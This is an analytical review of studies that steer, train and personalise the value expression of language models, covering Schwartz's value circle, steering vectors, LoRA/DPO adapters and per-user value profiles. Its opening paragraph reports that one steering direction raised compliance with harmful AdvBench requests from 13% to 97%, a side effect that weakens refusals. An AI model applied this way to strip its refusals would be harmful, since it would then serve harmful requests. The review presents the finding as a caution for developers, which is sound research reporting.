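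Much of what prompting adds to the vectors is shared across values. When the team subtracted each unprompted vector from its prompted counterpart, the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. The team then added the average difference to the activations of models that had received harmful requests from AdvBench and a prompt encouraging them to comply. The requests' success rate rose from 13% to 97% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 27% to 89% for Qwen2.5 7B. This direction therefore seems to strengthen obedience to instructions in general, and a developer who builds a value vector from prompted replies may also weaken the model's refusals.

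Prompted vectors also narrowed the wording. When the team steered towards achievement, the most frequent words included "achievement" and "goals" with the prompted vector, and "work" and "project" with the unprompted one. A value rater that responds to a value's name would therefore score the prompted vector's replies higher, even if both vectors produced the same advice.

The team also looked for the parts of the model that produce these directions. Each layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies its fixed output direction by that number and adds the result to the stream. The researchers ranked neurons by the size of their output direction's component in the plane formed by a value's two vectors, and selected the top 15% as *value neurons*. More of these neurons contributed to what the two vectors share than to what is specific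 to either, and amplifying the shared ones often raised the value most. However, an automated method for describing neurons found a recognisable value-related meaning in only 5% to 9% of the value neurons.

The circular arrangement the paper reports comes from the shared parts of the vectors. These parts matched the positions of Schwartz's four broad groups fairly well, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. The differences between prompted and unprompted vectors did not form a circle.

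### Decisions that moved and interpretations that didn't

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked whether one direction can represent both the abstract idea of a value and its role in a decision. They tested six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. Only some of these resemble Schwartz's values.

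They found the directions with probes rather than mean differences. GPT-4o wrote abstract descriptions related and unrelated to each value, then scored every token's relevance from 0 to 6. A probe predicts that score from the activations *x*:

score = max(0, *w* · *x* + *b*)

The team fitted the weights *w* and the constant *b* to GPT-4o's scores, then used *w* as the steering direction. The best direction for detecting a value isn't necessarily the best for producing it. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, probes identified value expression with an F1 score of about 0.95. But steering Qwen2.5 7B with the probes' weights raised questionnaire scores by 1.7 to 1.9 points, while steering with mean differences raised them by 2.4 to 2.8.

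The probes had seen only abstract descriptions, yet they also responded to the right value in stories and in explanations of decisions. For curiosity, one such story was about children deciphering an old diary, without the word "curiosity". The team then steered the models in three tasks:

| Task | Invented example for curiosity | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret an abstract description | Is this passage about wonder and inquiry related to curiosity? | none on average |
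| Judge an event | Is this story about exploring a cave related to curiosity? | moved in the intended direction |
| Make a decision | Do you explore the cave or go home? | moved in the intended direction |

Zhang, Kang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors inside the model, which steering can't easily move. But they removed events and decisions on which a model was already nearly certain, and didn't filter the abstract descriptions in the same way. Most of the descriptions had obvious answers, because GPT-4o developed them from sentences and had been told to name the value in every relevant one.

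The model's certainty alone could explain the missing effect. If steering multiplies the odds of a "yes" by 2.7, a probability of 50% rises to 73%, but one of 99% rises only to 99.6%. The team acknowledges that such polarised answers resist steering. Removing them from all three tasks would show whether abstract interpretations are any more stable than decisions.

### Comparing twenty directions with the circle

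Steering one value successfully doesn't show that the model represents how values relate to one another. Abootorabi and colleagues therefore extracted directions for twenty values, the nineteen in Schwartz's refined theory plus objectivity, and compared every pair.

The researchers built 26,428 samples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer meant to be neutral. About 97% came from Touché23-ValueEval, a collection of arguments that people had labelled with values. The original argument was used as the answer expressing the value, and a language model wrote the other, for instance by questioning the cost of a proposal or pointing out side effects. The researchers used 200 samples per value, 90% of them to find the value's direction in the model's activations and the rest for testing.

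Before comparing the directions, they subtracted the average of all twenty from each. This removes whatever the directions have in common, such as the difference between human and machine writing. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair and compared it with the similarity the circle predicts, cos(*k* × 18°) for values *k* steps apart by the shorter way round. For independence of thought, the predicted similarity is 0.95 with independence of action (one step), 0 with power over people (five steps) and −1 with tradition (ten steps).

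The researchers compared seven steering methods. Four start from differences between activations. The simplest, contrastive activation addition, uses the mean difference. Sparse activation steering does something similar, but first uses a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the activations as a small number of active features. A third rotates the activations towards the value, and a fourth moves them there in many small steps. The other three search for a change that makes the model more likely to give the desired answer.

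The table shows how well the similarities in Qwen3.5 9B matched the predicted order, measured by Spearman correlation over all 190 pairs of values. The last column shows how much steering raised the base model's accuracy in choosing the answer that expresses the target value.

| Method | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Gain on the target value, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse activation steering | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
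| Contrastive activation addition | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| Rotation | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| Many small steps | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| Raw activations, no steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| Optimised on outputs: BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| Optimised on outputs: OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| Optimised on outputs: COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |

OPT raised the target value about as much as sparse activation steering did, but its directions had almost no relation to the circle. Many changes can make a model choose the right answer, so a method that optimises only for that answer may not find a change that reflects how the model represents the value.

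Even the best match, from sparse activation steering, is only partial. Its linear correlation is also 0.51, so the circle accounts for about 26% of the variation in similarity between pairs. The published *p*-value, below 10⁻¹³, overstates the certainty because it treats the 190 pairs as independent, although they come from only twenty directions. Shuffling the values around the circle many times would give a fairer test.

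With every method, the directions matched the circle less closely after instruction tuning. Abootorabi and colleagues call this *value geometry drift*, but they compared only one base model with its tuned version, at a single layer for each method. Tuned models can still reproduce the circle in questionnaire answers when they play suitable characters, so the pattern may have weakened in these directions without disappearing from the model.

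### Cross-value transfer

The researchers also tested whether steering one value affects the others as the circle predicts. They steered the model towards value *A* and measured how often it then chose the answer expressing value *B*. Doing this for every ordered pair of values gave 380 effects.

Some directions affect everything, and some values are easy to raise. To correct for this, the team subtracted the average effect of steering towards *A* and the average change in *B*. It then multiplied each remaining effect by the predicted similarity and averaged the results:

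transfer score = average of (remaining effect of *A* on *B*) × cos(*k* × 18°)

The score is high when neighbours gain more than average and opposites gain less. Another measure uses the average effect at each distance around the circle. It equals 1 if the averages fall with every step and −1 if they rise with every step. In Qwen3.5 9B, the methods based on activation differences scored from 0.33 to 0.83, and those optimised on outputs scored from 0.08 to 0.20. In Llama 3.1 8B, the methods based on activation differences scored from 0.43 to 0.99, and those optimised on outputs had negative scores.

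Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that the better directions lift compatible values and suppress opposing ones, but the corrected effects show only that opposing values did worse than average. For example, if steering towards security raises accuracy by 12 points on conformity and 4 points on stimulation, and the average gain is 8, subtracting that average gives +4 and −4, even though the model expresses stimulation more often than before. The uncorrected effects would show whether steering suppresses any values.

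Steering that matched the circle better also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.84 across 14 combinations of method and model. The gain on the target value predicted transfer almost as well, with a correlation of 0.78, so stronger steering could also explain the better transfer. The two explanations are especially hard to separate in Llama 3.1 8B, where three of the methods based on activation differences raised the target value by 18 to 20 points, compared with 6 to 8 for the methods optimised on outputs. The evidence that structure matters is stronger in Qwen3.5 9B, where the gains were closer.

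### Is the circle in the model or in the texts?

A vector depends on the texts as well as on the model. One argument can express several values, and people who label an argument as caring may often label it as concerned with equality too. The samples for these two values would then contain similar or even identical arguments and produce similar vectors, so the circular arrangement of the vectors could come from how people labeled the texts.

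Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other sets of samples. One was a fresh selection, one paraphrased every question and answer, and one used arguments with a single label wherever possible. The table shows the correlations with the circle:

| Model and method | Original | Fresh | Paraphrased | Mostly single-label where available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, sparse activation steering | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
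| Qwen3.5 9B, contrastive activation addition | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, raw activations | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sparse activation steering | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, contrastive activation addition | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, raw activations | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The paraphrases make it unlikely that particular words produce the circle. Topic could still contribute, because rewording an argument about religious customs doesn't change its topic.

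The single-label check addresses overlapping labels more directly, but some values had too few suitable arguments, so only about half of the arguments in the new set had a single label. The correlations fell in both models, most sharply in Qwen3.5 9B. Overlapping labels may have produced part of the original match, but the drop could also come from using different arguments. Because about half of the new set still has several labels, the check can't show how much of the circle would remain without any overlap. It also covers only the directions, not the transfer tests, in which the same argument might count towards two neighbouring values.

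A separate test with moral foundations avoids the label problem. It used 1,200 samples based on Reddit posts that at least three annotators had unanimously assigned to one foundation. Directions computed from activation differences were slightly more similar within the two families of foundations than between them, by 0.04 to 0.10 in cosine similarity. For raw activations, the gap was about 0.001. This supports the idea that steering directions reflect some moral structure, but moral foundations theory doesn't arrange the foundations in a circle, so the test can't check for a circular structure.

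How well the results match the circle clearly depends partly on the model, since the same method matched it better in larger Qwen3.5 models. The correlation for contrastive activation addition rose from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.34 at 2 billion, 0.41 at 4 billion and 0.46 at 9 billion. Comparisons between model families are less certain, because the paper reports two different correlations for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.37 in its comparison of models and 0.50 in its comparison of methods. That gap is as large as the gain from the 2-billion to the 9-billion Qwen model.

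Larger models may just represent the meaning of arguments better. As a control, researchers could calculate the same mean differences from the text alone, using a simple embedding model or word counts. If these also gave a correlation near 0.5, the circle would be a property of the labelled arguments, and any good representation of them would contain it. Abootorabi and colleagues report no such control. Their evidence shows that some steering directions are arranged partly like human values, but it doesn't show that the model holds those values.

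### Predicting side effects from the model's own links

Schwartz's circle predicts which values should change together, but researchers can also learn these links from the model itself. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, did this with instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. They used 17 dimensions from psychological questionnaires, including achievement, empathy, religiousness and anxiety disorder, though the last isn't a value.

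The models answered as each of 100 invented people and also without a role. The team combined each of these 101 settings with each of 25 features from a sparse autoencoder, which gave 2,525 sets of scores. To steer with a feature, they amplified it a hundredfold at the words "your values" in the prompt.

The Peter–Clark algorithm, an established procedure, turned these scores into a causal graph. It starts with a link between every pair of values and removes a link if the two values' scores become unrelated once other values are held constant. It then determines the direction of the remaining links where the data allow. If an arrow runs from achievement to resilience, for example, steering achievement should also change resilience, but not the reverse.

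The researchers tested the graph on 25 new roles and new questions. They compared it with a reference graph that GPT-4o had drawn with guidance from Schwartz's theory. The table shows how often values changed when each graph predicted a change and when it did not:

| Model and steering method | Model's graph: predicted / not predicted | Reference graph: predicted / not predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, roles | 69% / 56% | 51% / 60% |
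| Gemma 2B, features | 57% / 51% | 43% / 53% |
| Llama 3 8B, roles | 57% / 47% | 45% / 50% |
| Llama 3 8B, features | 74% / 46% | 49% / 55% |

The model's own graph helped in all four cases, most clearly when the team steered Llama with features. It still missed many side effects, since about half of the values it predicted would stay the same changed anyway. The measure also counts score changes in either direction, so it doesn't test whether the graph predicts the right direction.

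The reference graph did worse than no graph, because the values it predicted would change did so less often than the others. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that models' values are structured differently from people's. But the links meant to represent human values were GPT-4o's guesses, not measurements of people, and Schwartz's theory describes which values are compatible, not which one causes another to change. The comparison shows that these two models differ from GPT-4o's guesses, which is much weaker evidence that they differ from people.

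Features had narrower effects than roles. A role changed an average of 14.6 of the 17 dimensions in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, whereas a feature changed about four in either model. This comparison favors features, because a new name, job and personality type would be expected to change many things at once. Neither features nor direct instructions to hold or reject a value were consistently stronger. Features were better at raising values in Gemma and lowering them in Llama, while instructions were better at lowering values in Gemma and raising them in Llama.

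The causal graphs are consistent with the partial circle in the steering directions, because two values can have similar directions without one influencing the other, and the circle explained at most about a quarter of the variation in similarity. A developer who wants to steer one value can therefore use the circle as a reasonable first guess about side effects, but measuring them in the model itself is safer.

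## Changing values by training

Further training changes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in earlier training, or adds new ones. Prompts and steering vectors leave the weights unchanged. After further training, the model can express different values without any instruction in the prompt. A few hours of training can strongly change a small model's answers to value questions, but the effect on its judgments and actions is weaker and harder to predict.

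### Adapters and preference pairs

*Supervised fine-tuning* means training on example requests and answers, as in instruction tuning. Adjusting all 8 billion weights of even a small model is expensive, so researchers often use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). This method keeps each original weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

new *W* = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank *r* of 32, *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows, so training adjusts 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many. The constant α scales the addition. Developers can store the two small matrices, called an adapter, in a separate file and remove them to restore the original model.

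*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) learns from pairs of answers to the same request *x*, one preferred (*y*⁺) and one rejected (*y*⁻). For each pair, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives it, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is lower when the preferred answer gains more probability, relative to the original model, than the rejected one does. A higher β keeps the model closer to the original because a smaller change is enough to make the loss low.

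Before training, the two probabilities are equal for each answer and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63 with a β of 0.1. The loss depends only on how much one answer's probability changes relative to the other's, so it also falls if both answers become less likely and the rejected one's probability drops by a larger factor.

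To make a model value security more, a developer might rate a reply that recommends saving six months' salary before quitting a job above one that recommends resigning today. But the model learns from every difference between the replies, which may include their tone or length.

### A target point among ten values

*Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) was an early proposal for training a model towards a whole value profile. It described both a model's answers and the developer's goal as points in a space with one dimension for each of Schwartz's ten values. Training would then reduce the distance between the answers and the goal. Developers at the time mostly described their goals as a list of risks to avoid, or as being helpful, honest and harmless.

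They collected 5,000 answers to 2,500 questions, most of which were written to provoke harmful replies. GPT-4 labeled each answer as supporting a value (+1), opposing it (−1) or having no clear connection with it (0). The labeling was repeated with five prompts, and three people with master's degrees in psychology corrected the labels that varied most between prompts. The team then trained an evaluator on the labels to score new answers during training.

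Euclidean distance in this space doesn't account for the circular arrangement of values in Schwartz's theory. If the developer's target is benevolence alone, an answer that expresses only universalism and one that expresses only power are both √2 away from it, even though the theory places universalism next to benevolence and power nearly opposite.

Later work kept the idea of a target but defined it differently. In their survey of 106 models, Zhang and colleagues used a set of profiles instead of a single one. Other researchers have trained models to lower one value at a time or to rewrite answers to fit a requested profile.

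### Training on survey answers alone

In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked whether training a model to answer a values survey differently would also change its behaviour elsewhere. In the first version, they built profiles over 20 values and reported substantial changes in moral judgments and in behaviour in text-based games. The revised version, *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025), uses Schwartz's original ten values and tests Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

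The researchers wrote 594 statements that each express a value, and combined them with differently worded instructions to make 16,000 survey questions. They recorded each model's rating of every statement on a scale from 1 to 6. To weaken security, for example, they changed all the security ratings to 1, kept the model's own ratings for the other nine values, and trained an adapter on the result. As a control, they trained another adapter on the unchanged ratings.

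On statements the models had not seen, ratings of the target value fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points, while ratings of the other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Hedonism was an exception, falling by at most 0.6 points when it was the target. It had the fewest test questions, so the training data may have contained too few statements about it.

The team tested moral judgment with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. GPT-4o labelled this as a conflict about security. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to judge the writer at fault.

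The score adds the change in probability of the verdict expected from someone who cares little about the value, subtracts the change for the opposite verdict, and gives half credit for the remaining one:

| Value that training lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
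| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Weighted average | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

These figures look larger than the underlying changes because a shift of 10 percentage points from one verdict to its opposite counts twice, giving a score of 20. Qwen3's average of 18.5 therefore represents a shift of about 9 percentage points. Security alone accounts for more than half of that average.

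The published results for each adapter also cover only posts about its own value. If the security adapter made Qwen3 harsher towards everyone, it would score well on posts like the one about the loan even if it made no specific change to how the model weighs security. Testing it on posts about tradition or benevolence would show whether this happened.

Conformity ratings fell by 1.9 to 3.1 points in the survey, but judgments did not move in the expected direction. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the wording of their conformity statements. About three-quarters contained words such as "obey" or "rules", and only a fifth contained words for active choices. When GPT-4o rewrote the statements to describe actions, the scores became slightly positive, between 2.0 and 3.6. Rewriting the universalism statements in the other direction changed Qwen3's score from 14.6 to −11.8. If rewording the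 statements can reverse the effect, the adapter has probably learned something narrower than how important the value is.

Raising values worked less well than lowering them, partly because most ratings were already high. In the MACHIAVELLI text games, training against achievement lowered the score in all three models. Training against power had mixed effects, and in Llama 3.1 it increased the games' measure of power.

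Supervised fine-tuning changed the Reddit judgments more than DPO or steering vectors, whose average scores ranged from −3.6 to 1.2. However, the test may favour fine-tuning because it trained the model to answer with a single number, which is similar to choosing a short verdict, whereas DPO used comparisons between whole statements.

### Keeping the facts while changing the values

Training can also degrade a model's knowledge. VISA, by Chen and colleagues, tries to avoid this by leaving the original model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its answers. One component estimates how strongly the original answer expresses each of Schwartz's ten values, and another converts a request such as "make this more security-minded" into changes to those ten scores. The second model, a version of Qwen3 4B, receives the original answer and the resulting target scores.

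For each answer, the rewriter produces eight versions during training. Each version earns a reward for matching the target profile and another for preserving the facts:

reward = (cosine similarity to the target profile + 1) + factual consistency

Training makes the model more likely to produce versions that score above the group's average and less likely to produce the others. A separate language model judges factual consistency by checking whether the old and new answers imply each other.

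In VISA, the rewriter is instructed to keep the core advice and change the emphasis and the reasons. If the original answer recommends saving before leaving a job, a rewrite for a security profile might stress protecting one's family, and one for a self-direction profile might stress the freedom that savings bring. Neither should recommend leaving right away. VISA therefore preserves the facts partly by limiting how much a change of values can alter the answer.

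| Rewriter | Factual consistency | Match with the target profile |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before training | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini, simple prompt | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, detailed rules | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| VISA | 0.87 | 0.71 |

VISA has the highest consistency, but prompted models match the target profile better. Training improved Qwen3's match by only 0.03, so it mainly taught the model to preserve the original text. Returning the original answer unchanged would give perfect consistency and might also match the target fairly well, because more than half of the individual value scores in the training data stay the same. The published comparison doesn't include this baseline. Another table in the paper lists VISA's consistency as 0.76 when it uses Qwen3 4B, which would put it below GPT-4o mini.

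VISA also found that training on facts can unintentionally shift a model's values. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on maths problems raised its accuracy on a maths test from 52.2% to 57.7%, but also shifted its cultural values by 0.077 on the paper's measure. Rewriting the training examples using a value profile chosen to limit this drift reduced it to 0.044, with almost the same accuracy.

### Measuring what moves with the target

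Testing only the target value can make harmful training look successful. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example set at a crowded health fair. Before an intervention to suppress the value of power, a model guided families to services and offered to watch their children. Afterwards, it avoided directing anyone and waited quietly. The intervention reduced the model's tendency to take control but made it less helpful.

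To measure such effects, the researchers created 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries. For each scene and each of 56 specific values, they generated one action that expresses the value and one that suppresses it, for a total of 29,568 actions. Models rated the actions before and after an intervention, and the researchers combined the ratings into scores for Schwartz's ten values.

They then correlated the changes in each pair of values across scenes. Here is an invented example for an intervention against power:

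| Invented scene | Change in power | Change in achievement | Change in tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Clinic | −0.3 | 0 | +0.2 |
| School | 0 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Average | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Achievement and tradition change by the same amount on average, but achievement falls most where power falls most. Achievement's rank correlation with power is therefore 1, while tradition's is 0, a difference that averages alone don't show. Chen and Shen combine the sizes of all the correlations, ignoring sign, into a single score, which they call a tax because it measures how far values fail to change independently.

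Chen and Shen report that interventions with similar effects on the target can have different taxes. In one DPO run against power, two saved versions of Qwen3 4B had gains of 0.120 and 0.109 but taxes of 0.126 and 0.158. Most taxes in the study are around 0.12, which implies a typical correlation of about 0.12 or less. The test set has only about 80 scenes, and two unrelated sets of 80 changes typically correlate at about 0.11 by chance, so much of the measured tax could be noise. Rating the scenes twice with an unchanged model would show how much, but they report no such control.

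### Side effects and the circle

Chen and Shen say that the side effects reflect Schwartz's circle, because the values most involved in joint changes, often conformity, tradition and security, lie next to each other. But the circle describes how pairs of values relate, and a value's total involvement doesn't show how it changes with any particular other value. Three values chosen at random from the ten would also lie next to each other about 8% of the time.

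They also found that strong links often connect values far apart on the circle. Whether such links fit the theory depends on their sign, so it would be more informative to average the links at each distance, as in the tests of cross-value transfer from steering vectors.

Nie and colleagues' survey results show that training can separate values that usually go together. Training Qwen3 to value benevolence less lowered its benevolence rating by 3.5 points but changed its ratings of the other nine values by an average of only 0.3, although the theory suggests universalism should fall too. The circle therefore places little limit on how a developer can change a model's survey answers, at least when the training data explicitly holds the other values in place, as it did here.

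### Training compared with prompts

Chen and Shen's results for Qwen3 4B allow a direct comparison. A positive gain means that the target value moved in the intended direction:

| Intended change | Prompt with eight examples | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less hedonism | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Less power | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| More security | 0.16 | −0.12 | −0.15 |
| Less stimulation | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

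Prompts did better than DPO in three of the four cases and about as well in the fourth. The training figures average several saved versions, including early ones, so they may understate the best result. Both methods moved security in the wrong direction. The taxes were similar for prompts and training, between 0.09 and 0.14.

The effects of training should last longer within a conversation than those of an instruction, which the model may gradually stop following. But none of these studies tests this in long conversations. Later training may also undo the change, since even training on maths problems can shift a model's values.

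A prompt takes almost no effort to write but lengthens every request. In Nie and colleagues' study, training one adapter took about three hours on a single high-end graphics processor. The adapters also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points on average. VISA leaves the original model's knowledge intact but has to pass every answer through additional models.

Ordinary training also gives a model the same value profile for every user. If a developer trains a chatbot to put security first, a user who wants bolder career advice has to override that default with a prompt, and one-sided training can make a model worse at following such prompts. VISA accepts a different target profile for each request, and a developer can keep separate adapters for individual users.

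## Matching a model to one person's value profile

Of two users thinking of leaving a steady job, one may care most about independence and the other about supporting a family, so the same advice can't suit both equally well. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, adapted a model's advice to individual people's value profiles. They tested prompts, activation steering and further training on the same task, so the methods can be compared directly.

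### Choosing values for each question

The profiles came from a nationally representative sample of 959 people in the US who had completed the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. Poole and Jahanbakhsh selected 152 of them, eight for each of the nineteen values, choosing people who ranked that value highest and whose profiles differed as much as possible. This selection covers the whole circle of values but makes unusual priorities far more common than they are in the population. For example, eight people put power over others first, the same number as put caring first.

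Language models wrote 1,501 requests for advice, each setting two values from different broad groups against each other. In one, the writer has been offered a six-month residency to document street vendors, but three older neighbours rely on the writer for medication deliveries and the writer's sister needs help with newborn twins. Other models checked that people could reasonably defend either choice. The final test paired each of 132 requests with each of 152 profiles, so each personalized method produced 20,064 replies.

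Most of a person's nineteen values have little to do with any one question. A prompted language model therefore gives each value a relevance of 0, 0.5 or 1, and a simple rule combines this with the user's profile:

priority = user's centred score × relevance to the question

The two values with the highest results become the targets. Here is an invented user who asks whether to leave a steady job to start a business while supporting a parent:

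| Value | Centred score | Relevance | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | +1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-direction (action) | +1.1 | 1 | +1.10 |
| Stimulation | +0.9 | 0.5 | +0.45 |
| Benevolence (caring) | +0.6 | 1 | +0.60 |
| Power over resources | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| Personal security | −0.8 | 1 | −0.80 |
| Tradition | −1.3 | 0 | 0 |

The targets are self-direction and caring. Hedonism is this user's highest value, but the question doesn't involve it. Stimulation has a higher centred score than caring but is only partly relevant. The prompt defines the two targets and instructs the model to prioritise them over up to two relevant values that the user scored below average. Here, those are personal security and power over resources.

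The published rule is flawed because it can rank values highly even when they are irrelevant to the question. If this user had scored −0.6 on caring and −0.9 on stimulation, only self-direction would have a positive result, and hedonism and tradition, both irrelevant here, would tie for second place at 0. Ranking only the relevant values would prevent this.

### How closely the advice matched

All the prompts told the model to take a clear side and answer in two to four sentences. A value rater based on GPT-4o mini then scored how strongly each reply expressed each value. The main result is the rank correlation between these scores and the user's profile, calculated only over the values relevant to the scenario. GPT-4o also rated each reply's logical quality from 1 to 5.

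For activation steering, the researchers added the steering vectors of both target values. For training, they used LoRA adapters trained with DPO, one for each value, so a developer doesn't have to train a new model for each user. The table shows the results, with logical quality for Llama only:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Logical quality (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
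| No personalization | 0.131 | 0.096 | 0.064 | 4.00 |
| Demographic details | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.067 | 3.95 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 0.399 | 0.214 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 0.541 | 0.354 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering alone | 0.336 | 0.343 | – | 3.46 |
| Activation steering and selected values | 0.478 | 0.543 | – | 3.16 |
| LoRA-DPO alone | 0.377 | 0.249 | – | 3.70 |
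| LoRA-DPO and selected values | 0.522 | 0.593 | – | 3.41 |

Telling a model the user's age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation made almost no difference. A second measure, which also accounts for how far apart the values are, ranked all eight methods in the same order on Llama.

Selecting values for each question worked better than giving the model the full profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute this to the focus on relevant priorities, but another of their tests complicates that explanation. When they removed the instruction about lower-priority values and named only the two most important relevant ones, Llama's correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295 in a smaller set of replies, about the same as with the full profile. The improvement therefore depended on also telling the model which relevant values mattered less.

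There is other evidence that irrelevant information makes models less accurate. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a user's preferences and asked which of two replies the user would prefer. The best models chose correctly less than 75% of the time when they had the full profile, which included about 200 statements about values. With only the relevant preferences, they were right over 99% of the time. That score is so high partly because the team kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 always chose correctly from the relevant preferences. The gap still shows that models can miss information in a full profile that they would use correctly on its own.

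How much steering and training add depends on the model. With Llama, both clearly improved on the prompt alone. With Qwen3, the prompt alone reached 0.541, and activation steering raised this only to 0.543 while lowering logical quality from 3.49 to 2.74. The researchers tuned the steering settings less carefully for Qwen3, so better settings might help. A developer whose model already follows instructions well may still gain little from steering its activations.

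The residency example shows how the quality of advice can suffer. The user valued achievement and self-direction highly. With activation steering and the prompt together, Llama recommended the residency without mentioning the neighbours or the twins. It also warned that staying with the residency might mean missing the chance to create something important, which contradicts its recommendation. LoRA-DPO with the prompt produced the same recommendation, along with a suggestion to delegate the existing commitments.

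LoRA-DPO may reduce quality less than the automatic judge's scores suggest. When 52 people rated a sample of replies, they scored those from LoRA-DPO with the prompt 0.22 points lower than unpersonalized ones, whereas the drop in the judge's scores was 0.56. But people agreed only weakly with each other (0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement) and with the judge (0.21). They did not rate any replies from activation steering, which had the lowest scores.

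### Users who value power and achievement

Poole and Jahanbakhsh report that self-enhancement values were the hardest to steer. Even with the best method, the correlation was only 0.41 for users whose top value was power over others, compared with 0.61 for those whose top value was protecting nature. They suggest that the models' cautious, prosocial defaults make personal ambition harder to express.

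Much of this gap comes from how well the model matched each group before personalization. Averaging the published Llama results for users whose highest value is achievement or either kind of power gives a correlation of 0.01 without personalization and 0.44 with the best method. For users whose highest value is a self-transcendence value, the averages are 0.21 and 0.57. The first group gained slightly more but still got advice that matched its values less well. A company that offered the same method to everyone would therefore match some users' values better than others'.

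### What readers noticed

Most of these results depend on a language model's judgement of which values a reply expresses. To check this, the researchers asked 51 people to rate ten replies each, half of them unpersonalized and half written with the selected values in the prompt. The ratings ran from 1 to 6:

| Values rated | No personalization | Selected values in the prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
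| The two targets | 4.44 | 4.62 | +0.19 |
| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 | +0.01 |
| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

(The changes come from unrounded averages.) The prompt raised only the target values. But 0.19 points is less than 4% of the rating scale's range, and few users would notice the difference in a single reply. The stronger methods might have a more visible effect, but this check did not include them.

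The automatic rater's scores had a correlation of 0.48 with people's ratings. Agreement may be lower on the main measure, because the comparison with people's ratings included irrelevant values, which are fairly easy to tell apart from relevant ones, while the main measure requires the rater to order the relevant values correctly. The results are therefore better evidence about which method works best on average than about how well any particular reply fits its user.

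### Profiles written in sentences

Researchers can also describe someone's values without a questionnaire. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model read a person's past ratings, for example of offensive messages, and write a short description of the values behind them. They trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from this description.

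To measure how much the description preserves, they compared it with giving the second model the past ratings themselves:

share preserved = (loss with no information − loss with the description) / (loss with no information − loss with past ratings)

The loss is lower when the model gives the person's real answer a higher probability. If it is 0.90 with no information, 0.83 with the description and 0.80 with past ratings, the description preserves 0.07/0.10, or 70%. In the four large datasets, the best descriptions preserved more than 70%. (In one of these datasets, about moral judgements, the "raters" were named values, rights and duties instead of people.)

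Demographic details generally helped little here too, except in a survey of political opinions, where people's political affiliation predicted their answers well. Such details may therefore be more useful for predicting opinions on public issues than for matching personal advice.

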